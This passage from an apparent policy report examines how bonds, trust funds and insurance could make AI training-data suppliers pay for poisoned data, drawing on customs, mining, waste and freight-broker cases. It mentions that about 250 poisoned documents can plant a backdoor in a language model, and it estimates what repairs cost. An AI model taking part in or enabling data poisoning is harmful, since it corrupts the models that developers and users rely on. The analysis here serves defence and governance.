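The policy ended because of how the agency had applied it. Thailand and India complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that their exporters were paying for other industries' defaults. Crawfish importers owed $85 million of the $130 million in special duties left unpaid in 2003, while shrimp importers had no such history. The WTO's appeal body accepted that governments may demand reasonable security, but found these bonds unreasonable as applied to shrimp. It did not strike down the underlying directive, according to *Guilt by Association*, an academic article on the dispute. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (2009) ended the bond requirement that April. In August, in *National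 Fisheries Institute v. United States Bureau of Customs and Border Protection* (2009), the U.S. Court of International Trade held that the requirement had been arbitrary and capricious.

A regulator that singled out one kind of data supplier, such as sellers of AI-generated text, could face the same objection. The regulator would be safer publishing one formula for all suppliers, with written grounds for a reduction, and requiring a larger bond only where it had evidence of greater risk.

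### Customs bonds in 2026

Since the shrimp case, the agency has developed a statistical model that gives each importer a risk score based on 11 factors, including payment history. Officials use the score to decide which importers must buy an extra bond for a particular shipment. The agency told GAO that in tests on past data the model predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether importers would pay their bills. That figure may overstate the model's usefulness, because if 95 per cent of importers pay anyway, a model that always predicted payment would be just as accurate but would find no defaulters.

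The basic formula is still 10 per cent, so higher tariffs have made many bonds too small even for firms that import no more than before. The agency counted a record 27,479 insufficient bonds in fiscal year 2025, with a combined shortfall of nearly $3.6 billion, according to B2B News' *Trump’s tariffs trigger £2.8 billion bond crisis* (2026).

The formula can also set the bond too high. The government has refunded some emergency tariffs, but *Insufficiency Calculation Clarification* (2026), by Avalon, a firm that arranges customs bonds, explains that the agency still counts the duties importers originally declared. An importer that declared $900,000 and got $400,000 back would still need a $90,000 bond, although 10 per cent of what it finally paid is $50,000. A formula based on data sales would also have to specify whether to subtract refunds and cancelled contracts.

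EY's *US President issues Executive Order strengthening customs enforcement* (2026) explains that the June 2026 executive order on customs also called for larger bonds, a minimum level of tangible American assets, or both. By mid-October the agency had not set a new bond amount, according to Shapiro. A rule published on 6 November instead restricts who may import. From January 2027, a foreign importer must pass a government security inspection or use a customs broker that has passed one, according to Newsroom America's *CBP to Require CTPAT Validation for Foreign Importers of Record* (2026). The agency's audits had found $1.16 billion of revenue lost through foreign importers since 2020, and the agency had recovered about 3 per cent of it.

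### Trying the formulas on a data supplier

The supplier in the running example has $500,000 in assets and should be making a $40,000 check. Suppose it sells $2 million of data a year. A customs-style bond of 10 per cent of annual sales would be $200,000. Even if every case of harm were traceable, the supplier would need a bond of $1.5 million, or 75 per cent of its annual sales, for the check to pay for itself.

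If the owners put up the $200,000 in cash, the supplier would have $700,000 to lose. The check lowers the yearly probability of that loss by two percentage points, so the check is worth $14,000 to the supplier, compared with $10,000 without the bond. The bond would therefore give the supplier a reason to pay for a check costing $12,000, but not one costing $40,000.

The same $200,000 looks much more useful if the supplier forfeits it for missing a check. The table uses the detection rates from the earlier examples:

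| Reason for losing the money | Amount the supplier must stand to lose | Cash bond | Bond as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, if every case is traced | $2 million | $1.5 million | 75% |
| Harm, if one case in five is traced | $10 million | $9.5 million | 475% |
| Poison found in delivered files, if buyers prove half of all cases | $2 million | $1.5 million | 75% |
| Missed check, if audits catch a quarter | $160,000 | $160,000 | 8% |
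| Missed check, if audits also wrongly accuse 5% of careful suppliers | $200,000 | $200,000 | 10% |

All of these are break-even figures. In the last two rows, the bond only guards against the supplier's own assets disappearing.

Setting the bond at 10 per cent of sales works for missed checks partly by luck. A supplier with the same data but only $400,000 in sales would save just as much by skipping the check, yet its bond would be only $40,000. A better formula would divide the cost of the required checks by how much skipping them raises the chance of a forfeit. With the figures above, that is $40,000 ÷ 0.20, or $200,000, five times the cost of the check. The regulator can find both numbers by asking a few auditing firms to quote for the check and testing its own auditors on records with known omissions.

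Sales are an even poorer guide to the harm that poisoned data could cause. Customs duties are at least the same kind of debt that a customs bond secures. The price of a dataset mostly reflects production costs and demand, but 250 documents in a cheap collection could be enough to plant a backdoor. A supplier could also reduce its bond by charging less for data and more for consulting.

Yearly bonds can also accumulate. If a supplier renews a $200,000 bond each year and buyers have two years after a sale to claim, up to three bonds may be open to claims at once, and the surety could owe $600,000 in total. Foley & Lardner calls this stacking, and it is one reason sureties sometimes want more collateral from importers than the customs formula alone would suggest.

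### What it costs to repair a poisoned model

A regulator could instead estimate repair costs as British Columbia does, by listing the tasks and asking what an outside firm would charge for them. Retraining may be the largest item, and its cost depends on when the poisoned data entered training.

A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes about six calculations for each parameter per token of text. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens would therefore take about 5 × 10¹⁸ calculations. A modern processor doing 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second would finish in a little over three hours, which would cost about $10 at a rental price of $3 an hour.

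Pretraining a 13-billion-parameter model, the size of the largest that Souly and colleagues trained, requires about 260 billion tokens at their usual ratio of 20 per parameter. On the same assumptions, this takes 14,000 hours of processor time and costs about $42,000. A model ten times larger also needs ten times as much text, so it costs 100 times as much to train, or $4.2 million. The biggest commercial models cost far more.

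Developers save copies of a model during training, but they may not have a clean one to restart from, because they usually shuffle pretraining data, which spreads the poisoned files across the whole run. Further training on clean data weakens some backdoors, but a buyer could not be sure that a backdoor was gone.

For a fine-tuned model, staff time would cost much more than computing. Here is an invented estimate for a developer that paid $100,000 for a collection and needs to replace a suspect tenth of it, with staff at $150 an hour:

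| Task | Cost |
|---|---|
| Find and remove the poisoned files (80 hours) | $12,000 |
| Buy replacement data | $10,000 |
| Retrain the model (40 hours, plus about $10 of computing) | $6,000 |
| Test the repaired model and release it (200 hours) | $30,000 |
| Allowance for surprises (25%) | $14,500 |
| Total | $72,500 |

A repair bond should depend on the number of buyers, because one bad file can reach all of them. If the supplier's $2 million in sales comes from 20 developers that each paid $100,000, the repairs would cost $1.45 million in total. If it comes from two developers that each paid $1 million, the repairs would cost $370,000 in total, including $100,000 for each developer to replace a tenth of the data. The 10 per cent bond is $200,000 in either case. A mine bond doesn't need this adjustment because a mine has only one site to restore.

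The bond should probably not cover the cost of pretraining a very large model. A single buyer's claim for $4.2 million would leave nothing for the other 19 buyers. The developer also decides how large its model will be, often without telling the supplier. A fair rule might limit each buyer's payment to a fixed amount, say $75,000, and leave a developer with more at stake to negotiate extra cover or test the data more thoroughly.

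### Finding the figures

Nobody has published a reliable average for the cost of removing a backdoor from a commercial model. A regulator could get a first estimate by paying a laboratory to poison a model, give it to engineers who don't know which files are responsible, and record how many hours they need to repair it. A dozen such exercises on different kinds of data would cost far less than setting every bond at the wrong amount. Developers could also report their costs to the regulator in confidence whenever they repair a poisoned model.

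The regulator could publish standard hourly rates for computing, as British Columbia's industry guide does for earth-moving equipment. It would have to update them often, because computing prices and model sizes change much faster than equipment costs.

A risk score could then adjust the amount, but regulators have no record of defaults by data suppliers to base one on. They could begin with a few published discounts for practices that are easy to verify, such as signing every release, and revise these once they have claims to study. The score could also reflect the supplier's finances. After the owner of Yukon's Wolverine Mine sought protection from its creditors in 2015, the government faced a shortfall of C$24.9 million in the mine's security. In a later review, the accounting firm PwC advised governments to examine a mining company's accounts, parent company and exposure to falling prices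 before licensing it, as Weber and colleagues recount.

### Harm to third parties

Harm to people outside the sale is the hardest cost to include when setting the bond. If a poisoned coding model puts security holes into thousands of programs, the losses depend on who uses those programs and what attackers do with them. The $20 million loss in the running example is invented, and a real loss could be much smaller or larger.

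Mine bonds mostly avoid this problem by excluding accidents. In British Columbia they cover the expected cost of closing a mine, but not a disaster such as a waste dam failing. One such dam, at the Mount Polley mine, broke in 2014 and released about 24 million cubic metres of waste into nearby lakes and rivers. Indigenous organisations have since proposed that each company post a bond and that the whole industry pay into a fund through a levy on production. In 2016 the province's auditor general recommended some form of security for unexpected harm, but the province still has none.

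Data suppliers could have a similar arrangement, with a modest bond to cover missed checks and repairs and a shared fund to cover harm to outsiders. If registered suppliers sold $1 billion of data a year, a 1 per cent levy would raise $10 million, so the fund would need two years to collect enough to cover one $20 million loss. The supplier in the example would pay $20,000 a year, which is much easier to afford than a $9.5 million bond. But a flat rate would give careless suppliers no reason to improve, as with the flat fees that Michigan's tank owners once paid, so suppliers that fail an audit should pay a higher rate.

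## Choosing the form of security and keeping it in force

A regulator that has set a $200,000 bond must still decide what to accept as security. A supplier could deposit cash, buy a guarantee from a bank or surety, pay into a shared fund, or simply promise to pay. These options differ widely in cost, and in mining, waste disposal and freight, some of them proved to be worth little when someone tried to collect.

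### What each form costs and who loses the money

A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay a beneficiary, such as a regulator, if the bank's customer fails to perform a specified duty. Boyd explains that banks typically grant one for a year and extend it while the customer's credit stays good. If the bank stops extending it and the customer finds no replacement, a well-drafted letter lets the regulator draw the money before the letter expires.

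In a pooled fund, many firms pay in and the fund covers those that fail. Idaho has a bond pool for mines, and Alberta charges all oil and gas operators a levy to clean up the wells of bankrupt ones. A self-bond is a firm's own promise to pay, without collateral or a surety. The regulator accepts it based on the firm's accounts.

Suppose the owners of the supplier in the running example withdraw most of its money, leaving $50,000, just before it forfeits $200,000. The table assumes that locked-up cash costs the owners 5 per cent a year, that a bank charges 2 per cent and requires half the sum as a deposit, and that a surety charges 3 per cent and requires no collateral.

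| Form of security | Yearly cost to the supplier | Claimant receives | Owners lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash deposit | $10,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Letter of credit | $9,000 | $200,000 | $150,000 |
| Surety bond | $6,000 | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| Pooled fund | Depends on the levy | $200,000, if the fund has it | $50,000, if the fund pursues them |
| Self-bond | Nothing | $50,000 at most | $50,000 |

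A claimant does equally well from cash, a letter of credit or a surety bond, provided the bank or surety is solvent. The choice does affect the supplier's owners, so a regulator that wants to change their behaviour has a reason to prefer cash even though it costs more. The form matters most for suppliers that may not be there to pay. A supplier that still had its original $500,000 would itself pay the claimant the full $200,000 under almost any of these forms.

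### How the form changes a firm's choices

*Environmental bonds and public liability for resource extraction site cleanup* (Insley, 2024) models a firm whose only asset is a licence to drill one gas well in Alberta. Over 50 years, as the gas price changes, the firm decides whether to drill, when to pause production and when to close the well. It is supposed to clean up the site at the end, but it can go bankrupt instead if that is cheaper.

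With no security, the firm always prefers bankruptcy to cleaning up. A cash deposit equal to the full cost of the cleanup removes the advantage of bankruptcy, because the firm gets the deposit back if it does the work. Under a surety bond, the firm pays its yearly fee, goes bankrupt anyway and leaves the surety to pay for the cleanup.

A surety that expects this must charge a high fee. When cleaning up costs C$1.35 million, Insley calculates a break-even fee of C$145,000 a year, or about 11 per cent, whereas oil and gas firms usually pay 3 to 5 per cent. Real firms probably pay less because most have other assets and want to stay in business. A one-product data supplier with few assets is closer to the firm in the model, and a surety that understood this might charge it far more than 3 per cent or refuse to cover it.

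Insley also finds that security can cost more than it saves. In the C$1.35 million case, the deposit discourages so much drilling that the government loses more in taxes and royalties than it would have spent on cleanup. With a more typical cleanup cost of C$135,000, the licence's combined value to the firm and government is C$1.253 million with the deposit and C$1.277 million without it. The deposit does better if the cleanup cost rises by 18 per cent a year from year 30, because the firm then closes the well earlier, while the work is still cheap.

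These results shouldn't persuade a data regulator to do without security. In the model, the government always cleans up, so neighbours suffer no harm, and the firm's care has no effect on the cost. Insley asks whether firms would take less care if they knew the state would pay. A bond for training data is mainly meant to make suppliers more careful. The comparison between cash and a surety bond applies to training data much better, since it depends only on the firm having little else to lose.

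### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

A 1977 law requires American coal companies to post a bond before they can get a mining permit (OSMRE, *Reclamation Bonds*). The law lets states accept self-bonds, which many of the largest companies used. WORC, a group that campaigns against self-bonding, reports in *Now is the time to end self bonding* that the three largest companies filed for bankruptcy between August 2015 and April 2016. Insurance Journal (2016) reported that Peabody, Arch and Alpha had $2.2 billion of self-bonds between them. Peabody had $1.14 billion of that total, and $10 billion of debt.

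The companies had qualified for self-bonding partly through subsidiaries that looked financially healthy but depended on the same parent. According to Mining Technology, regulators were reluctant to make struggling companies buy surety bonds because they feared the expense would bankrupt them. Bankruptcy then strengthened the companies' position because, as Carbon Tracker points out, they could threaten to liquidate and leave taxpayers with the mines unless they were allowed to keep self-bonding. In Wyoming, the three companies struck deals that promised about 16 cents for each dollar of reclamation they owed.

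The public avoided the worst outcome because the companies reorganised and kept mining. Arch and Alpha replaced their self-bonds as they left bankruptcy, and Peabody announced in March 2017 that it would do the same, according to the Sightline Institute (2017). Self-bonds had totalled $3.86 billion nationwide during the crisis, according to Earth Track's *Self-Bonding in an Era of Coal Bankruptcy*. By 2017 they totalled $1.2 billion, about 12 per cent of the $10.2 billion in coal securities, as MINE reported. A failed data supplier would be less likely to reorganise, because its customers could buy elsewhere.

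GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018) recommended that Congress end self-bonding for coal. It found that regulators had trouble judging a company's finances, deciding whether it qualified, and getting the self-bond replaced when the company no longer qualified. Congress had not acted by February 2026. In 2000, the BLM, which manages federal land, stopped accepting corporate guarantees for the hard-rock mines it oversees (BLM 2019).

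For data suppliers, the simplest rule is to accept no self-bonds. The best argument for self-bonds is that they spare rich companies a needless expense. Boyd cites an official estimate that letting landfill firms rely on their own accounts would save them about $77 million a year. But a large company would pay only about $6,000 a year for a $200,000 surety bond, and a regulator could easily spend more than that checking the company's accounts.

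### Weak security for hazardous waste

When an American hazardous waste site stops taking waste, its operator must close it safely, for example by capping it, and then monitor and maintain it, usually for 30 years. The operator must show in advance that it can pay for both stages. It may use a trust fund, a letter of credit, a surety bond, insurance, a guarantee from its parent company, or a test of its own finances. Boyd's 2001 review cites an audit from that year in which the inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that 19 per cent of the facilities studied did not comply with these rules. Some that did comply had security that might not have paid out.

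The financial test was slow to detect trouble. Dow Corning went from a high credit rating to bankruptcy between 1994 and 1995, largely because of lawsuits over breast implants. It then submitted unaudited figures to show that it still passed the test for a site in Michigan, in effect claiming that bankruptcy had improved its balance sheet. Even an honest firm had until 90 days after the end of its financial year to report a failure, so if its finances collapsed in February, it could wait until the end of March the following year.

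Some operators bought cover from a captive insurer, an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. One captive's assets were mostly money its parent owed it, so the insurer would have been short of funds just when the parent failed. The inspector general concluded that the captive policies in the audit did not meet the rules.

The rules let operators pay into trust funds over many years, and a significant number of facilities failed before their funds were full. Some banks also released money to operators without the regulator's approval.

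Even an independent insurer's policy could contain exclusions that forced the state to go to court. The manufacturer Ekco Housewares filed a policy it knew had unacceptable exclusions and backdated it to hide years without cover. A court imposed a $4.6 million penalty, which was reduced only slightly on appeal.

Some details of these rules may have changed since 2001, but a data regulator could face all of these problems. It could avoid most of them by refusing captive insurers and financial tests, and by prescribing the bond's wording so that suppliers and sureties cannot add exclusions.

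An exclusion for wilful misconduct would be especially damaging in a data bond, because the bond would pay nothing when a supplier planted the poison itself. Under the American rules for oil tankers, a guarantor can refuse to pay if the ship's owner caused the spill by wilful misconduct, though not because the owner lied to the guarantor. Boyd cites a case in which an appeal court held that fraud by the bonded firm does not release a surety unless the beneficiary took part. A data bond should state this rule expressly.

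### When the surety fails or leaves

In 2000 the US Treasury removed Frontier Insurance Company from its list of approved sureties because of its weak finances. Frontier had written the closure bonds for 35 of Michigan's 198 solid waste landfills. Boyd reports that most of its customers found another surety, but two large ones did not. Safety-Kleen, a waste company, had relied on Frontier for about half of its security and went bankrupt the same year. It missed three deadlines for replacing the bonds. The EPA could have shut its sites, but closing them would have cut off the income that paid for looking after the waste. The coal producer AEI Resources had $680 million of Frontier bonds. After Frontier lost its approval, a rating agency downgraded AEI's debt, and other sureties then refused to cover the company.

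West Virginia depended heavily on one surety and on a state fund that was too small. Coal companies there post bonds for part of the cost of reclaiming mined land, and the fund is supposed to pay the rest. When the coal company ERP Environmental Fund ran out of money in 2020, the state asked a court to appoint a receiver instead of claiming on the company's bonds. Officials feared that so many claims at once could bankrupt the state's main coal surety and overwhelm the state fund.

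Approved sureties rarely fail. Between 1984 and 1990, the Treasury removed about 0.95 per cent of them from its list each year, usually for financial weakness. At that rate, a surety has about a 5 per cent chance of losing its approval within five years. A regulator can accept that risk for one supplier, but if a single surety covers most of the trade, its failure would leave most suppliers looking for new bonds at the same time. The regulator could limit each surety's market share, although a cap would be hard to apply if only one or two companies wanted the business.

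Sureties can also leave a market while still solvent, as many left mining in the early 2000s. Reclamation bonds were only about 1 per cent of the surety business, and they tied up a surety's capital for years against costs that were hard to predict. FindLaw's *Mining and the Vanishing Surety Bond Market* puts the typical premium at about 1 per cent a year on a bond that could be worth tens of millions of dollars. Most mining companies could not afford to post cash or a letter of credit instead. The market later recovered, and *Reclamation Bonds* (Early and Gorton, 2022) describes sureties as the preferred guarantor for American mines.

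Data bonds would be a small and unfamiliar line of business, so a law that closes every supplier without a surety bond could close careful ones that sureties refused for reasons unrelated to their data. Suppliers should be able to deposit cash instead, perhaps in instalments. If sureties withdrew altogether, a pooled fund could provide temporary cover. It should cover only suppliers that had passed their latest audit, because otherwise it would attract those that sureties had good reason to refuse.

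### Freight brokers and the $75,000 bond

Freight brokers resemble small data suppliers more closely than mines do. A broker finds a trucking company (a carrier) to move a customer's goods, collects the customer's money and pays the carrier. It needs little more than an office and a telephone, and if it fails, dozens of carriers may go unpaid. Every American broker, whatever its size, must have $75,000 of security, as either a surety bond or a trust fund. If claims exceed that amount, the claimants may have to share it.

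If a broker closes owing carriers $1.5 million, a $75,000 bond pays each carrier five cents on the dollar. Buyers of poisoned data could fare almost as badly. In the earlier repair example, twenty developers each needed $72,500, or $1.45 million in total. A $200,000 bond would pay each of them $10,000, about 14 cents on the dollar. If the supplier had also missed a check, the regulator's claim for the forfeit would leave them with even less, so the law should require that buyers be paid first.

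Until this year, freight brokers' $75,000 security was often not available to pay claims. Rynerson (2026), in *Freight Broker Bonds Just Got Harder to Get*, explains that brokers could back a trust fund with personal loans, unpaid invoices, property and sometimes cryptocurrency, which nobody could turn into cash quickly. Brokers could also keep booking loads for 45 days or more after claims had used up their security, and some did so deliberately.

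Stricter rules took effect on 16 January 2026. A trust fund may now hold only cash, Treasury bonds and irrevocable letters of credit from federally insured banks, and the trustee must be able to turn its assets into cash within seven days. Loan and finance companies can no longer act as trustees, according to *Broker and Freight Forwarder Financial Responsibility Rule Overview and Compliance Requirements*, a summary by FMCSA, the federal agency that regulates trucking.

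The regulation *Property broker surety bond or trust fund*, in the eCFR, requires a surety to report within two business days any payment that takes the security below $75,000. The agency then writes to the broker, which has seven business days to restore the full amount or show that the report was a mistake. If it does neither, the agency suspends the broker. The agency's summary gives seven calendar days, but the regulation is binding. If a surety pays a claim on a Monday and reports it on Wednesday, and the agency writes to the broker that same day, the broker has until the Friday of the following week.

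There is little early evidence on these rules. Rynerson, who runs an agency that sells the bonds, says many sureties have stopped writing them. An established broker with a good record can still get a bond for about $1,500 to $3,500 a year, but sureties now routinely ask first-year brokers for collateral, often around $25,000. He thinks this is good for carriers because it keeps out brokers that would not have paid them. He may be right, but he has a financial interest in the bonds, and he gives no figures on how many brokers the regulator has suspended or whether carriers are losing less money.

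Before the rules took effect, FreightWaves' *FMCSA's tighter bond enforcement looms over freight brokers in 2026* predicted that suspensions could remove thousands of brokers and send business to the largest ones. It also warned that one big claim could start a collapse, because a suspended broker earns no money to refill its bond. Rynerson reports that new and weakly financed brokers are struggling to get cover, which supports only part of this forecast.

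A freight broker that deposits $25,000 in collateral is risking its own money on a third of the bond, so it has more reason to be careful than it would with an ordinary surety bond. Sureties usually drop the collateral requirement after one clean year, which is sensible for freight because a carrier knows within weeks that it hasn't been paid. A data supplier's first year may look clean only because nobody has found the backdoor in its data, so its collateral should stay in place for longer.

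### Cancelling and refilling a data bond

A surety that becomes worried about a client will want to cancel. It must give 30 days' notice to cancel a freight broker's bond, whereas the hazardous waste rules in Boyd's review required 120 days for a bond or letter of credit. Waste sites need more time because the waste is still there, and still dangerous, after cover ends. A data supplier can stop selling the day its cover ends, so 30 days should be enough, provided the old bond still covers everything the supplier sold before then. Under the freight rule, likewise, the surety remains liable after cancellation for contracts the broker had already made.

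The surety should have to notify the regulator directly when it cancels a bond, and the regulator should show the cancellation on the public register, so that developers don't buy from a supplier whose bond has lapsed. Someone also has to be responsible for reading the notices. Boyd quotes testimony to Congress about American mining regulators who let letters of credit worth about $425,000 expire.

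Seven business days is a reasonable time to refill a bond after the surety has paid a claim, but it is much too short to settle whether a file contains poisoned data. Under the freight rule, a surety may treat a claim as valid after the broker has had seven business days to respond, and may report the broker before paying anything. A dishonest buyer could use such a rule to get a competitor's supplier suspended. For data, the deadline for refilling the bond should start only when the surety pays or a neutral examiner upholds the claim.

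Several buyers may have claims on the same bond, and paying the first in full could leave nothing for the rest. When a freight broker fails, the agency publishes a notice and the surety must accept claims for another 60 days. A data regulator could likewise publish the hashes of the poisoned files and give buyers 60 days to search for them, which software could do quickly. The surety could then divide the money fairly.

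The supplier may have closed by then and thrown away its records, so it should give a copy of its logs and signed hash lists to the regulator or an independent custodian each time it releases a dataset. An auditor could then tell whether the supplier had made the required checks.

### How long cover should last after a sale

In the earlier example, a broker sold poisoned data in 2027 and a customer discovered the backdoor in 2030. A "claims-made" insurance policy from 2027 would pay nothing, because it covers only claims that arrive while it is in force. An "occurrence" policy could pay, because it covers events that happen while it is in force, even if the claim comes years later. Insurers prefer claims-made policies because their liability ends sooner. Regulators sometimes make insurers accept late claims, but the extra period can be short. The fuel tank rules allowed six more months after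 a policy ended, whereas guarantors of oil tankers remained liable for claims made up to six years after a spill.

Long cover is expensive because yearly bonds accumulate. If each $200,000 bond stayed open for five years after the year it covers, six would be open at once. At 3 per cent, they would cost the supplier $36,000 a year, nearly as much as the $40,000 check. A single $200,000 bond covering all six years would cost $6,000 a year, but one claim could use up the cover for all six.

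Setting a different period for each kind of claim would be cheaper. An auditor can find a missed check soon after a sale, so that part of the bond could end once the supplier has passed an audit covering its last sales. Claims for poisoned files need longer, perhaps five years. The supplier could meet them from a trust fund, which Malone and Winslow (2018) recommend as a replacement for self-bonds in mining. If the supplier paid in 2 per cent of its $2 million annual sales, or $40,000 a year, the fund would hold $200,000 after five years.

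A supplier that failed after two years would have only $80,000 in the fund, the same weakness the EPA's inspector general found at waste sites. A surety bond could cover the missing $120,000 and shrink as the fund grows. The owners would gradually put more of their own money at stake, without having to provide it all at the start.

Neither the bond nor the fund would pay for a backdoor discovered after ten years. In *Bond What You Know and Insure What You Don't*, Early (2015) would leave uncertain risks of this kind to insurance, as would Boyd. Probably no surety would write a bond that covered every backdoor for as long as anyone used the data.

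The supplier also needs to know when it will get its money back. A mine inspector can look at replanted land before releasing a bond, and even then disputes are common. In Pennsylvania in the 1980s, appeals over the release of mine bonds took 16 months on average. No inspection can prove that a dataset has no backdoor, so a regulator that waited for proof would never release the money. The regulator should instead release the money on a fixed date unless a claim is pending, and the bank or trustee should need the regulator's written consent before returning it.

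### Owners who start again under another name

The owners of a failed supplier can close it, register a new company and go on selling the same data. American courts can sometimes hold the new company liable for the old one's debts. Boyd explains that a company that buys a business usually takes on its liabilities if it agreed to do so, if the two firms in effect merged, if the new firm merely continues the old one, or if the sale was a fraudulent attempt to escape debts. But a buyer of data would have to prove one of these in court, and the new company might close too.

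A register could stop this earlier. Each supplier would name the people who own or control it, and the regulator would refuse to register a company if any of them had controlled a supplier that still owed money on a forfeited bond. The bar would end when they paid. It should cover unpaid debts to the surety as well as to buyers, because otherwise owners could let the surety pay the buyers and then immediately start a new company. An owner whose supplier closed without debts, or who held a few shares and had no say in running it, should be free to start another one. Someone who had planted poisoned data or forged an audit record should face a much longer ban.

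Owners can hide behind a relative or a hired director, but it may still be possible to identify them from the data. If the regulator holds hash lists from every supplier, it can see when a new company's first release contains thousands of files that a closed one used to sell. Many suppliers collect the same public pages, so a match would justify questions but would not prove that the owners are the same. The owners could avoid a match by changing every file slightly, but they would then have trouble showing where the files came from.

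A supplier might also sell a doubtful collection to a firm with no assets, as some Texas operators probably did with old wells. The seller's bond should therefore keep covering its past sales, and the new owner should have to post its own bond before reselling the collection.

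## Finding out whether insurers would cover and police the risk

A law requiring data suppliers to carry insurance would work only if insurers were willing to sell it and could tell careful suppliers from careless ones. Michigan's tank insurers did both. Insurers so far sell a little cover for poisoned data, mostly to developers, and there is no good evidence that they can judge how good a supplier's checks are.

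### What a developer can buy

In October 2024 the insurer AXA XL began to offer data poisoning cover as an endorsement, an optional addition to its cyber policy. The endorsement is for businesses that build their own generative models. According to AXA XL (2024), it applies to contaminated training data in general, "not just the client's data", and the announcement mentions data clean-up and lawsuit costs. The endorsement therefore protects the developer that bought the bad files, not the broker that sold them. AXA XL's product sheet, *Gen AI endorsement for CyberRiskConnect*, gives no limit for poisoning claims and states that cover depends on the wording of each policy.

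Other insurers now advertise similar protection. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 threats to AI systems with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Eight products, including ones from Munich Re, Armilla and Testudo, appeared to cover data poisoning, and only two threats appeared to be covered by more. But the researchers counted a product as covering a threat if its marketing named the threat or used broad enough language, and they expect that reading the actual policies would lower the count considerably. They found no product that clearly covers losses from missing provenance records.

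Insurance for developers could still put some pressure on suppliers. An insurer that pays for a developer's repairs doesn't need to know which supplier delivered the poisoned data, so poor traceability matters less to it than to a supplier's insurer. Before selling the policy, it can ask where the developer gets its data. After paying a claim, it can usually sue the supplier in the developer's place, if it can identify the supplier.

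### What a supplier can buy

The policy closest to a supplier's needs is professional liability insurance, which technology firms usually buy as "technology errors and omissions" cover. According to Relm Insurance's *Tech E&O for AI Products*, it pays when a customer claims that a firm's product or service failed and cost the customer money. A developer that had to retrain a model might bring such a claim.

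Insurers have launched several AI products since 2025, but the ones with published limits suit firms that build or run models:

| Product | Published limit | Main cover | Use to a data supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC's AI liability policy (2025) | $50 million | Failures of AI agents, with an audit against the insurer's own standard | Small, because a supplier usually has no agent to audit |
| Vanguard AI, AI liability part (2026) | $25 million or more | Wrong outputs, poor model performance and agents' actions | Small, because the model belongs to the buyer |
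| Vanguard AI, cyber and technology part (2026) | $10 million | Break-ins, outages and failed technology services | Possibly large, if the insurer counts supplying data as a technology service |

Vanguard AI is a joint product of the insurer Chaucer and Armilla, a firm that specialises in AI cover. The two firms agree in advance how to divide a loss that falls under both parts of the product (Armilla, 2026). *The emerging AI liability market*, a timeline, lists a Lloyd's syndicate that added cover for model errors to its professional policies for technology firms in 2025. The policy limits show that insurers will accept large AI risks from some clients, but not that they would insure a small data broker.

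The usual conditions of a professional policy could also leave a supplier without cover. Most such policies have a retroactive date and don't cover work done before it. If a data broker sells a collection in January 2027 and buys its first policy that June, with a retroactive date in the same month, the policy won't cover a claim from a buyer who finds poison in the collection in December.

Insurers also often exclude problems that a client knew about before the policy began. If a supplier's filter flagged 5,000 documents and nobody examined them, the supplier might have trouble proving that it knew of no problem. It could even decide that it should not have run the filter. A compulsory policy should therefore exclude only poison that the supplier had already confirmed.

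The warranties that lawyers recommend to buyers, which promise that data contains no poison, may also be uninsured. Relm warns that policies may exclude liability that a firm took on by contract and would not otherwise have had, and these warranties could create such liability. A claim that the supplier checked its data carelessly has a better chance of being covered.

Cyber insurance mainly covers security failures. It might pay if an attacker broke into a supplier's server and replaced its files, but it might not pay if the supplier downloaded a doctored picture from an expired domain that the attacker had bought, because that involves no break-in. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, a review by the law firm Fenwick, finds that cyber policies are still the most stable source of AI cover, while insurers are narrowing professional liability policies for technology firms.

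### Exclusions for generative AI

Many older policies don't mention AI, so they may cover AI losses by default. Insurers call this "silent AI", and some are now trying to end it. In January 2026 Verisk, whose ISO unit drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies, which Carrier Management describes as follows:

| Form | What it excludes when the cause is generative AI |
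|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in cover for products and completed work |

The forms define generative AI as a system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses", as quoted in Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

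*ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that by April, Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had each filed to use these forms or their own equivalents. Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, searched state filings up to 31 July and found 4,078 records of such exclusions, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force. Nearly all concerned policies that small businesses commonly buy, including professional liability, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026).

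These records are of filings, so they don't show how many policies carry the exclusion. One insurer can produce dozens of records by filing in many states, and may then attach the exclusion to every policy or to very few. A Verisk vice-president who helped write the forms told the trade publication Claims Journal, in an article that Carrier Management republished, that he didn't yet know how many insurers were adopting them. But in November Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reported that exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies. A month earlier John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, had warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

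The Verisk forms matter little to most data suppliers, because general liability policies mainly cover injuries and damaged property. The $72,500 repair in the earlier estimate was a purely financial loss, so a general liability policy would probably not have paid for it even without the exclusion. The forms matter more if a poisoned model controls a machine that hurts someone. Professional policies usually don't cover injuries, so a supplier whose general liability policy included CG 40 47 might have no cover under either policy.

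Berkley's own "absolute" AI exclusion is a bigger threat, because the company wrote it for professional liability policies as well as directors' and officers' cover. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage* quotes the wording, which excludes losses "based on, arising out of, or attributable to" the use of AI. The exclusion defines AI as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. Carrier Management reports that it also applies when a client fails to identify content that a third party made with AI. A broker that unknowingly resold machine-written text could therefore lose its cover. So might a supplier that used an AI judge to search for poisoned data, even though a duty of reasonable care may require it to use one.

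Jones Day notes that American courts tend to read exclusions narrowly, but no leading case has yet settled what these particular exclusions mean. A regulator that required insurance would need to prescribe the policy's wording, as it should for a bond.

### Why poisoned data is hard to insure

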